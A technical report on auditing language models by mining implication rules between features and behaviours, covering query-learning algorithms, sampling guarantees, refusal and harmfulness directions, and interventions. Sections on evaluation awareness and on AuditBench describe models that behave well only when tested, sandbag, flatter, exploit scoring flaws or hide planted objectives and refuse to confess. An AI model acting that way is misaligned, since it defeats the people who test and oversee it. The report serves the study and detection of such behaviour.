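Starting from ten attributes, the three models accepted between 99 and 298 rules. Most of these included attributes outside the reference table, which left 11 to 43 rules per model to assess. Only 16% to 27% of those held in the reference table. With 20 starting attributes, the share ranged from 15% to 57%. Yang and Lee partly blame the descriptions, which often omit symptoms that the curated table lists. But ten candidates is also a very small sample. Even if they were random diseases that satisfied the premise, and every judgment was correct, the upper limit on the exception rate would be 26%. The system also recorded later contradictions without withdrawing the rules they contradicted, and one run logged 132 such contradictions.

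In another test, GPT-4o-mini judged each of the 19,520 cells of the reference table individually. Only 22% of its crosses were right, but 91% of the rules derived from its table held in the reference. The 91% could overstate how reliable the rules are, because a rule also counts as correct if no disease in the reference has all the attributes in its premise, which may be common with 160 attributes.

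Unlike Yang and Lee, auditors can run the model under audit and read its activations. They could have a language model write prompts that might refute a rule, then use the recorded activations, rather than the language model's answer, to decide whether the prompts refute it.

### Learning rules from queries

Exploration can be slow even when the final basis is short, because it goes through every closed set. Dana Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published an algorithm in 1992 that avoids this by using two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given set of attributes is closed. An equivalence query asks whether the current list of rules is complete and correct, and a negative answer comes with a set X on which the list is wrong. Starting with an empty list, the algorithm handles each X as follows:

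- If X satisfies all rules on the list but is not closed, the list is too weak. The algorithm looks for a rule whose premise has a smaller overlap with X that is also not closed, and replaces the premise with that overlap. If there is no such rule, it adds one with X as the premise and all attributes as the conclusion.
- If X is closed but violates some rules, those rules are too strong. The algorithm deletes from their conclusions every attribute that X lacks.

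In the six-prompt example, four answers are enough to find r → h:

| Answer X | Closed? | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| cr | no | cr → cfhr |
| chr | yes | cr → chr |
| fr | no | r → chr |
| hr | yes | r → hr |

The queries always produce the stem base. For m rules with single conclusions and n attributes, the number of equivalence queries grows at most in proportion to mn, and the number of membership queries at most in proportion to m²n. A table with a trillion concepts but only one rule would therefore need few queries.

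Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a neural network, so the usual substitute is to draw random sets of attributes and check whether the list of implications is wrong on any of them. The resulting list is only probably approximately correct. *On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov, 2017) defines this with two parameters, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction ε of all attribute sets are closed under the list but not in the table, or closed in the table but not under the list.

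The necessary sample size follows from a short calculation. If the list is wrong on more than a share ε of the sets, the probability that l random sets all miss the errors is less than (1 − ε)ˡ, which is at most e^(−εl). The algorithm makes many such checks, and passing any of them by luck would end the search too early. We can therefore allow an error probability of δ/2 for the first check, δ/4 for the second and δ/2ⁱ for the i-th, which add up to less than δ. Setting e^(−εl) equal to δ/2ⁱ and solving for l gives

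l = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first check needs 369 random sets, the second 439, the tenth 993 and the hundredth 7,232. Borchmann and colleagues (2018) simplify the formula by rounding i ln 2 up to i, which raises the number for the first check to 400 and for the hundredth to 10,300.

These numbers are small, but the guarantee applies to sets of attributes drawn uniformly from all possible sets, not to inputs. A random set from 1,000 SAE features contains about 500 of them, whereas a real input may activate 40, so almost every sampled set is a combination that never occurs.

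As a result, a useless list can pass. The fruit classifiers with 32 neurons had at most 198,152 concepts out of 4.3 billion possible sets of attributes. A list whose only rule is that every input has all 32 attributes would be wrong on less than 0.005% of those sets, far below ε = 0.01. Borchmann and colleagues noticed this problem with sparse data and proposed a stricter standard, under which the list must give the right closure for all but a share ε of sets. This excludes some bad lists, but the sets are still drawn uniformly. If no input has all the attributes in a set, the set's closure contains every attribute. This is the case for nearly all random sets of SAE features, so the useless list gives the right closure for them.

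Their own test shows the effect on a small scale. The table described 101 animals and had a stem base of 141 rules. One run with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1 produced 24 rules, six of them false. One false rule was that every feathered animal that breathes is the size of a cat. The estimated precision, meaning the share of random sets of attributes from which the list derived only valid conclusions, was still 1.00. This is because almost no random set describes an animal in the table, and every conclusion is valid for a set that describes none.

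The calculation of l doesn't depend on the uniform distribution, so an auditor could instead draw a prompt from real use and take a random subset of its active features. The guarantee would then cover such subsets. Borchmann and colleagues suggest changing the distribution as future work. The guarantee would still depend on correct answers to the membership queries. Each query tests whether a set is closed, meaning that no attribute outside the set follows from it. Answering it therefore requires checking a series of rules, and for a neural network each check again requires a search for counterexamples.

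### Gender and occupation in BERT and RoBERTa

In *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the outputs of four masked language models, the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used sentences such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer" and recorded whether the model preferred "he" or "she" in the blank. The 26 attributes were five periods of birth, nine regions, ten occupations and two genders. A set of attributes counted as valid if the preferred pronoun matched the gender in the set.

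The classic algorithm assumes that the overlap of two valid sets is also valid, which is true when a list of implications defines the valid sets. It may not be true for a network, and then the algorithm may never stop. Blum and colleagues therefore check whether an invalid set is an overlap of valid sets already seen. If so, they exclude it with a separate rule that contains "or". Their algorithm always stops, and it is fast if few sets need such a rule. It learns the "Horn envelope", the strongest implications compatible with all valid sets.

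They replaced each equivalence query with a random sample, allowed 50, 100 or 200 such queries, and ran each setting ten times per model. With 200 queries, the same five rules appeared in all ten runs for all four models. Each is an exclusion, meaning that no valid set contains both attributes:

- priest and female
- mathematician and female
- footballer and female
- banker and female
- nurse and male

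The first of these rules means the model never preferred "she" for a priest. Period and region rarely mattered in the rules that appeared consistently with 100 queries.

More queries sometimes changed which rules a run produced. With 100 queries, no rule about lawyers appeared in at least seven of the ten runs on BERT-large. With 200, all ten runs produced "lawyer and female → Australia", meaning the model preferred "she" for a lawyer only if the sentence mentioned Australia. A rule that depends on one region is easy to miss in a small sample, and an auditor can't know in advance how many queries are enough.

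Increasing the number of queries from 50 to 200 raised the average run time from between one and about two hours to between 12 and 16 hours. But the attributes allow only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 sentences, counting "unknown" as an option for period, region and occupation. Running all 660 would have filled the complete table and given the exact basis without sampling. Learning from queries is worthwhile only when there are too many combinations to test them all.

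The rules also depend on how Blum and colleagues set up the test. The analysis treats a slight preference for "he" the same as an overwhelming one and allows only two genders. Earlier work also found that changing the tense of such a sentence can change the measured bias. The rules describe what the models predict, so they aren't evidence about which internal features exclude each other. An auditor could use the same algorithm on activations by replacing the pronoun test with a search for inputs that activate a given set of features. That search would be much harder, because no template turns a set of features into a prompt.

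### Conditions that differ between testing and deployment

The limits above apply only to the distribution the test inputs came from. Suppose that, among inputs that satisfy a rule's premise, no input is more than w times as likely in deployment as in testing. The exception rate in deployment is then at most w times the rate in testing. With 300 supporting inputs and w = 10, the upper limit rises from 1% to 10%. If deployment includes inputs that the test could not have produced, such as long conversations or documents in another language, no finite w exists, and the test results don't limit the exception rate on those inputs.

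Formal concept analysis has a notation for rules that depend on circumstances. Felde and Stumme (2021) use one table for each condition and call a rule valid under a set of conditions if it holds in every corresponding table. This is equivalent to stacking the tables and checking the rule once. Their example uses the buses and trams from a railway station in Kassel. On Sundays, every line that runs during working hours also runs in the evening. This rule fails on Saturdays because of tram line 7 and on weekdays because of bus line 55. Someone who had only the Sunday table would find the rule but could not tell from the table that it fails on the other six days.

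Testing may itself be such a condition. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. Models also often recognise when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites AISI tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a model that recognises tests may appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently after release.

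Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing a model's awareness of being evaluated increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding such awareness reduced it. A rule that connects harm and refusal could likewise depend on this awareness.

Let t stand for "the model considers that it is being tested". If t is present on every input, a mined rule h → r is really ht → r, and the table contains no evidence about harmful prompts without t. If t is present on 80% of inputs, the table contains some evidence about such prompts, but less than the rule's support suggests. For example, if 1,000 harmful prompts support h → r without exception, the upper limit on the exception rate is 0.3%. But only about 200 of these prompts lack t, and the limit for those is 1.5%. If models rarely suspect a test in ordinary use, 1.5% is the relevant figure. The share of inputs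 with t may differ considerably between single prompts and AISI's evaluations, so an auditor would have to measure it on the prompts actually used.

Adding a column for t would make the dependence visible, but the column is hard to fill. In the tests that IAPS cites, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for the previous model. A column based on what the model writes would therefore be empty for most of the inputs where t is present. An auditor could look for a feature or direction that represents t and use it to fill the column, but that column would have to meet the same standards of faithfulness as any other. Prompts and conversations from real use also help, because they provide rows from the condition the audit is about, even if nobody can tell which rows have t.

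## Whether a rule between activations bears on behaviour

Suppose that no search finds a counterexample to r → h, so the harm feature is active whenever the refusal feature is. The model might still refuse exactly the same prompts without the harm feature. The fifth premise of the audit argument is that a link between features affects what the model does. Observed activations alone can't establish this, however many prompts the auditor tries.

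### Four meanings of "tied"

An auditor who reports that a model ties refusal to harm could be making any of four claims:

1. Co-occurrence: harm is active on every tested prompt on which refusal is active.
2. Representation: the model represents whatever it refuses as harmful, even when the request is harmless.
3. Influence between features: changing one of the two features changes the other.
4. Influence on behaviour: the link between the features affects whether the model actually refuses.

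The table is enough to establish co-occurrence. To test representation, the auditor needs harmless requests that the model refuses, perhaps a question about how to kill a computer process. If the harm feature is active on those too, its link to refusal is not just a result of choosing prompts that were both harmful and refused. Testing either claim about influence requires changing the model's activations.

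Three tiny invented networks show why. Each receives a single number x, which measures how dangerous a request looks, and each has the harm feature h = max(0, x − 1). They differ in the rest:

| Network | Refusal feature | The network refuses when |
|---|---|---|
| A | r = max(0, x − 2) | r > 0 |
| B | r = max(0, h − 1) | r > 0 |
| C | r = max(0, h − 1) | x > 2 |

The two formulas for r give the same value for every x, so all three networks have identical activations and outputs on every input. They therefore have the same lattice and rules, including r → h. In network A, x causes both features and neither affects the other, and the rule holds only because any number above 2 is also above 1. In network B, harm causes refusal. In network C, harm drives the refusal feature, but that feature has no effect on the output.

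In experiments, the shared cause may be the choice of prompts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from mistaken refusals of harmless ones. It cautions that the harmful and harmless requests used different words and came from different datasets, so the classifiers' success in early layers may reflect surface differences. Similarly, two features that both respond to the style of one dataset would produce a valid implication.

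### Judged outputs as columns

The simplest way to connect rules to behaviour is to add columns for what the model did. A person or a second language model reads each reply and decides, for example, whether it is a refusal. R stands for an actual refusal, as opposed to the refusal feature r.

Suppose the model declined prompts 2, 3 and 6 of the six-prompt example. R then has the same extent as harm, so h → R and R → h both hold with support 3. The rule R → r fails because the model refused prompt 6, the burglary story, while the refusal feature was inactive. That inactivity had made the prompt look like a failure to refuse.

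Behaviour columns also need a threshold. *AuditBench* measures how strongly its models show their planted behaviours by having a language model score replies from 0 to 10 and counting those that score 5 or more. Sampling also adds error, because a model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. If a model refuses each of 100 harmful prompts 90% of the time, and the auditor records one reply to each, the chance that h → R holds is less than 1 in 30,000. If the auditor instead records ten replies per prompt and puts a cross under R when at least six are refusals, the chance is about 85%.

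These rules still describe only co-occurrence. In network C, r and R entail each other on every input, even though the refusal feature does nothing. A behaviour column can show that a feature predicts refusals, which may be enough for monitoring, but not that removing the feature would change the refusals.

### Suppressing and amplifying features

Setting the harm feature to zero distinguishes the three networks. At x = 3, all of them normally have h, r and R. With h suppressed, they differ:

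| Network | Attributes that remain | r → h | R → h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | r, R | fails | fails |
| B | none | holds | holds |
| C | R | holds | fails |

An auditor can add such altered runs to the table as new rows and recompute the rules, then test a causal question by looking for counterexamples. The auditor should keep the altered rows marked as a separate condition, since they may contain combinations that no ordinary prompt produces.

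The causal link can run in the opposite direction to the rule, and this affects which feature an auditor should change. In network B, r → h holds because refusal cannot become active without harm. The network computes h first, so amplifying r leaves h unchanged, and an auditor who tried only that would miss the link. For ch → r, the premise presumably comes first, so the natural test is to activate chemistry and harm together on prompts that lack them and see whether refusal follows. If refusal stays active when the auditor suppresses them, it may have other causes.

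Deng, Hu and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested whether SAE features that are active together also affect the output. They ran Gemma 2 2B on short prompts, such as one asking for the capital of China, and recorded the strongest features at each token in every layer. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. After dropping features active on more than 1% of ordinary text, they treated each connected group as a component.

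They then set one component at a time to zero. Typically only two or three components per prompt had a marked effect on the output, so a group of features could be active together without being important. The effects were often specific. The model normally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the component for China, its top answers were other capitals, led by Madrid at 39%. Without the component for capital cities, "Beijing" fell to about 6%, and "the" and "China" came first.

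Deng and colleagues also suppressed the components that matched the prompt and amplified others, to see whether the model would answer a different question. The table gives the average share of successful attempts. In country facts, for example, the concept is the country and the relation is its capital, currency or language.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
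| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For country facts, changing only the most influential feature of each component succeeded in 83%, 83% and 75% of cases. Groups of features therefore gave better control than single features, which is encouraging for formal concepts, whose intents are such groups. But correlation is symmetric, so the study tested joint activity rather than implications. The automatic feature descriptions were also unreliable, and no component from the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. In addition, the researchers chose the components partly by hand.

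An intervention may change a model's output only because it damaged the model. When Deng and colleagues removed the components for verbs, accuracy on country facts fell from 100% to 73%. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) controls for this by also removing random feature sets of the same size and similar activity. Removing the selected features lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type. In one combination, accuracy was 95.7% after the targeted removal and 98.3% after random removals. This difference of 2.6 percentage points measures the features' specific role better than the total drop does.

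An intervention that has no effect is also ambiguous. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied features that respond to a single vocabulary item, in six models and three families of SAEs. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's score for that item in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer. With one family, LlamaScope, the item returned to within twice its original rank 96% to 98% of the time, which suggests that other features carried the same information. If several features can each trigger a refusal, suppressing one of them may change nothing even though they all matter, so the auditor would have to suppress them together.

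### Rules proved from the network

Interventions test a rule on particular inputs. For some networks, a program can instead prove from the weights that a pattern of activations always leads to a certain output. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) does this for networks with ReLU neurons, which are either on (positive) or off (zero). Fixing the state of every neuron up to some layer makes that part of the network a linear function, so a solver can work with linear inequalities.

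Their illustration has two inputs and two layers of two neurons:

N₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), N₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

M₁ = ReLU(0.5N₁ − 0.2N₂), M₂ = ReLU(−0.5N₁ + 0.1N₂)

The network chooses class 1 if M₁ is greater than M₂. If N₁ is on and N₂ is off, then M₁ = 0.5N₁, which is positive, and M₂ = 0, so the network chooses class 1. This proves the rule "N₁ on, N₂ off → class 1" for infinitely many inputs. Only two of the five inputs in the example table support the rule, and on statistical grounds alone, they would not rule out an exception rate of 78%.

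To find candidate rules, Gopinath and colleagues recorded which neurons in a layer were on for many inputs and trained a decision tree to predict the output from those on and off states. Each path through the tree is a set of on and off conditions, much like a premise in a table with paired columns, and the output is a behaviour column. They discarded every path with an exception in the data and passed others to a solver. If the solver found a counterexample, they added conditions and tried again.

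Gopinath and colleagues ran their main test on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. One activation pattern in the fifth layer occurred with the output "clear of conflict" on 109,417 inputs, but it did not guarantee that output. They could prove the rule only after strengthening the pattern to constrain 48 neurons in that layer, and the proof took five minutes. The original pattern may still be reliable in practice, since this many supporting inputs would limit the exception rate to about 0.003% if they were a fair random sample.

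The Armstrong rules allow proved rules to be chained safely. Proving directly that one region of inputs always gives "clear of conflict" took 31 minutes. Proving that the region leads to the strengthened pattern, and that the pattern leads to the output, took seven minutes. For another region, the direct proof was unfinished after 12 hours. When the proof was split into parts that ran in parallel, no part of the longest stage took more than about two hours.

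The researchers also proved rules for a small digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons. For a larger and more accurate classifier, they only checked the rules on held-out images. They used patterns in a layer of 4,608 neurons in the larger classifier to classify images without running the remaining layers. Accepting patterns that were right at least 98% of the time cut running time by 22% and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%. Those patterns are partial implications, so they give no guarantee for any particular image.

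*Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) applies formal concept analysis to a network's weights instead of its activations. The network has five ReLU neurons and predicts from four attributes whether a person will donate blood. Each pattern of active neurons defines a cell of inputs on which the network is linear. Schmitt rounds the weights in each cell to binary numbers, which gives a three-dimensional table whose axes are cells, combinations of attributes, and binary digits. Concepts in this table are blocks of ones, which Schmitt turns into small logical trees.

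The trees together matched the network's accuracy of 74%. Four of the concepts, each at least 70% accurate on the people it covered, applied to 305 of the 356 people in the data. But the method needs one network input for every combination of attributes, so four attributes require 16 inputs and 20 would require about a million. It also approximates the network rather than proving what the network will do.

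The ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons, whereas each SAE that Deng and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B has 16,384 features and covers a single layer. An auditor of a language model would more plausibly follow the procedure used for the larger digit classifier, mining rules that end in an output and testing them on held-out prompts.

### Harmfulness and refusal in language models

This audit's running example has a real counterpart. Researchers can suppress refusals by removing a single direction from a model's activations, and many had assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

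The study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. It formed one cluster from harmful instructions that the model refused and another from harmless ones that it accepted. Harmful instructions that the model mistakenly accepted tended to lie closer to the first cluster at the end of the instruction, but closer to the second at the end of the prompt. Harmless instructions that it mistakenly refused showed the opposite pattern.

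If we treat these tendencies as exact, they give the following table, with h read at the first position and r at the second:

| Instructions | h | r |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | × | × |
| Harmless, accepted | | |
| Harmless, refused | | × |
| Harmful, accepted | × | |

In the first two rows, h and r entail each other, so those rows can't distinguish them. The last two rows refute both rules, so h and r don't always occur together once the test includes the model's mistakes. The third row also counts against the claim about representation, because the model refuses these instructions without representing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between the two directions for Llama 2. Such a low similarity would not have settled either question, because the angle between two directions doesn't determine which inputs have both attributes.

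Evidence of influence comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. To separate the two effects, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". They interpret the unchanged answer as a sign that the model's judgment had not changed.

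The result for harmfulness is strong, but the one for refusal is harder to interpret. A reader of the summary the researchers posted on LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not a refusal. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words typical of refusals. Their slides show that adding this direction also changes the answer to a request about making a bomb from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction promotes the word "No" for both harmful and harmless requests, an unchanged "No" for a harmless one is weak evidence that the model's judgment is intact.

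*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) later supported the separation. It found that a simple classifier can read harmfulness from the activations of base models, before any instruction training. In the instruction-trained versions, the feedforward layers add stronger and more specific signals for refusal.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied larger and larger parts of OLMo-3's representation of moral content from one request to a matched one. The model's moral judgments kept responding as he copied more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what a single harm direction produced. About three quarters of what causally drives refusal lay outside the moral content, so harm is only part of the cause of refusal in this model. The test used 42 pairs of requests, and refusal in Llama depends on moral content more broadly.

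The link also matters for behaviour. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A detector they built from the harmfulness representation alone was right on 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) aims to make models more robust by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions. In this report's terms, that would mean training a model so that h → r holds on more prompts.

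A lattice could add detail to this finding. According to the LessWrong summary, the harmfulness direction may vary between risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. An auditor could give each category its own column and add columns for persuasion and other jailbreak techniques. The rules might then show a difference that an average over all harmful prompts would hide, such as harm from weapons always bringing refusal, but harm from fraud doing so only when persuasion is absent (a condition that needs paired attributes).

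But the lattice would miss much of what Zhao and colleagues measured. It would show a jailbreak weakening the refusal signal only if the signal crossed the threshold. If each row were a single token instead of a whole prompt, harm and refusal would appear mostly on different rows, and the auditor might conclude that they exclude each other. The stem base of the four-row table is also empty, because every combination of h and r occurs. The main finding is the absence of two rules, so an auditor who reads only the rules would overlook it.

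### Trials on models with planted behaviours

To test whether implication mining helps auditors, researchers would need models whose hidden behaviours they already know. AuditBench describes a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which four teams examined a model secretly trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams found the hidden objective. In a later experiment by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only talk to the models failed to identify those that underperformed on purpose.

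AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so the test can be repeated. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and makes ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeds if any guess is right.

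| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three best tools did no better than chat alone. Tools that use the model's internals raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but did slightly worse than chat on models with the stronger training. SAEs provided little benefit overall, with some exceptions. For example, one model expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight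 with SAE features, although several other tools did better still.

None of the 13 tool configurations mines implications, and no audit using an implication basis over activations appears to have been published. Such a basis is most likely to help with conditional behaviours. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, which corresponds to the rule "user from Anthropic → only praise". None of the tools that use internals helped to find it. The SAE tool drew its features from 50 generic prompts, and if none of those came from an Anthropic researcher, an implication basis over the same prompts would have had no support for the rule either. Generating user messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. An auditor could use messages generated this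 way as the rows of the table.

A fair trial would give the same agent the same budget and prompts, with one of these aids each time:

- chat alone;
- the best prompting tool;
- a list of the strongest SAE features;
- a list of feature pairs ranked by confidence;
- a short list of implications with their support;
- an equally long list of implications from a table with shuffled columns.

If the ranked pairs helped as much as the implications, computing a basis would be unnecessary. If the shuffled list helped as much, the benefit would come from prompting the agent to investigate further. All lists should be short, because AuditBench found that noisy tools can distract the agent from approaches that would have worked. Removing rules that hold equally in the original Llama model would also help, since those can't reveal what the additional training changed.

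Linear probes belong in a separate comparison because they need labelled examples of a behaviour that somebody already suspects. That comparison would test a stated suspicion, such as that the model gives Anthropic's researchers special treatment. It could include a probe, an implication between two labelled columns, and the simpler method of asking the model the same questions under different user identities, which might well be enough for this behaviour.

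The researchers would have to fix the thresholds, the SAE and the minimum support in advance. AuditBench set aside 12 models with six of the behaviours for developing tools, so 32 models with eight behaviours remain that the developers have not used. With 16 runs on each of these models and success rates near 35%, the difference between two tools would have a margin of error of about six percentage points if all runs were independent. The true margin is larger because runs on the same model resemble each other. AuditBench's scoring ignores wrong guesses, so the trial should include models without planted behaviours and count how often each tool leads to a false accusation.

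A clear success on AuditBench would still need to be confirmed on other models. AuditBench's models acquired their behaviours through narrow additional training, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. A behaviour that developed gradually during ordinary training could involve many more features, and there may be no short rule to find.
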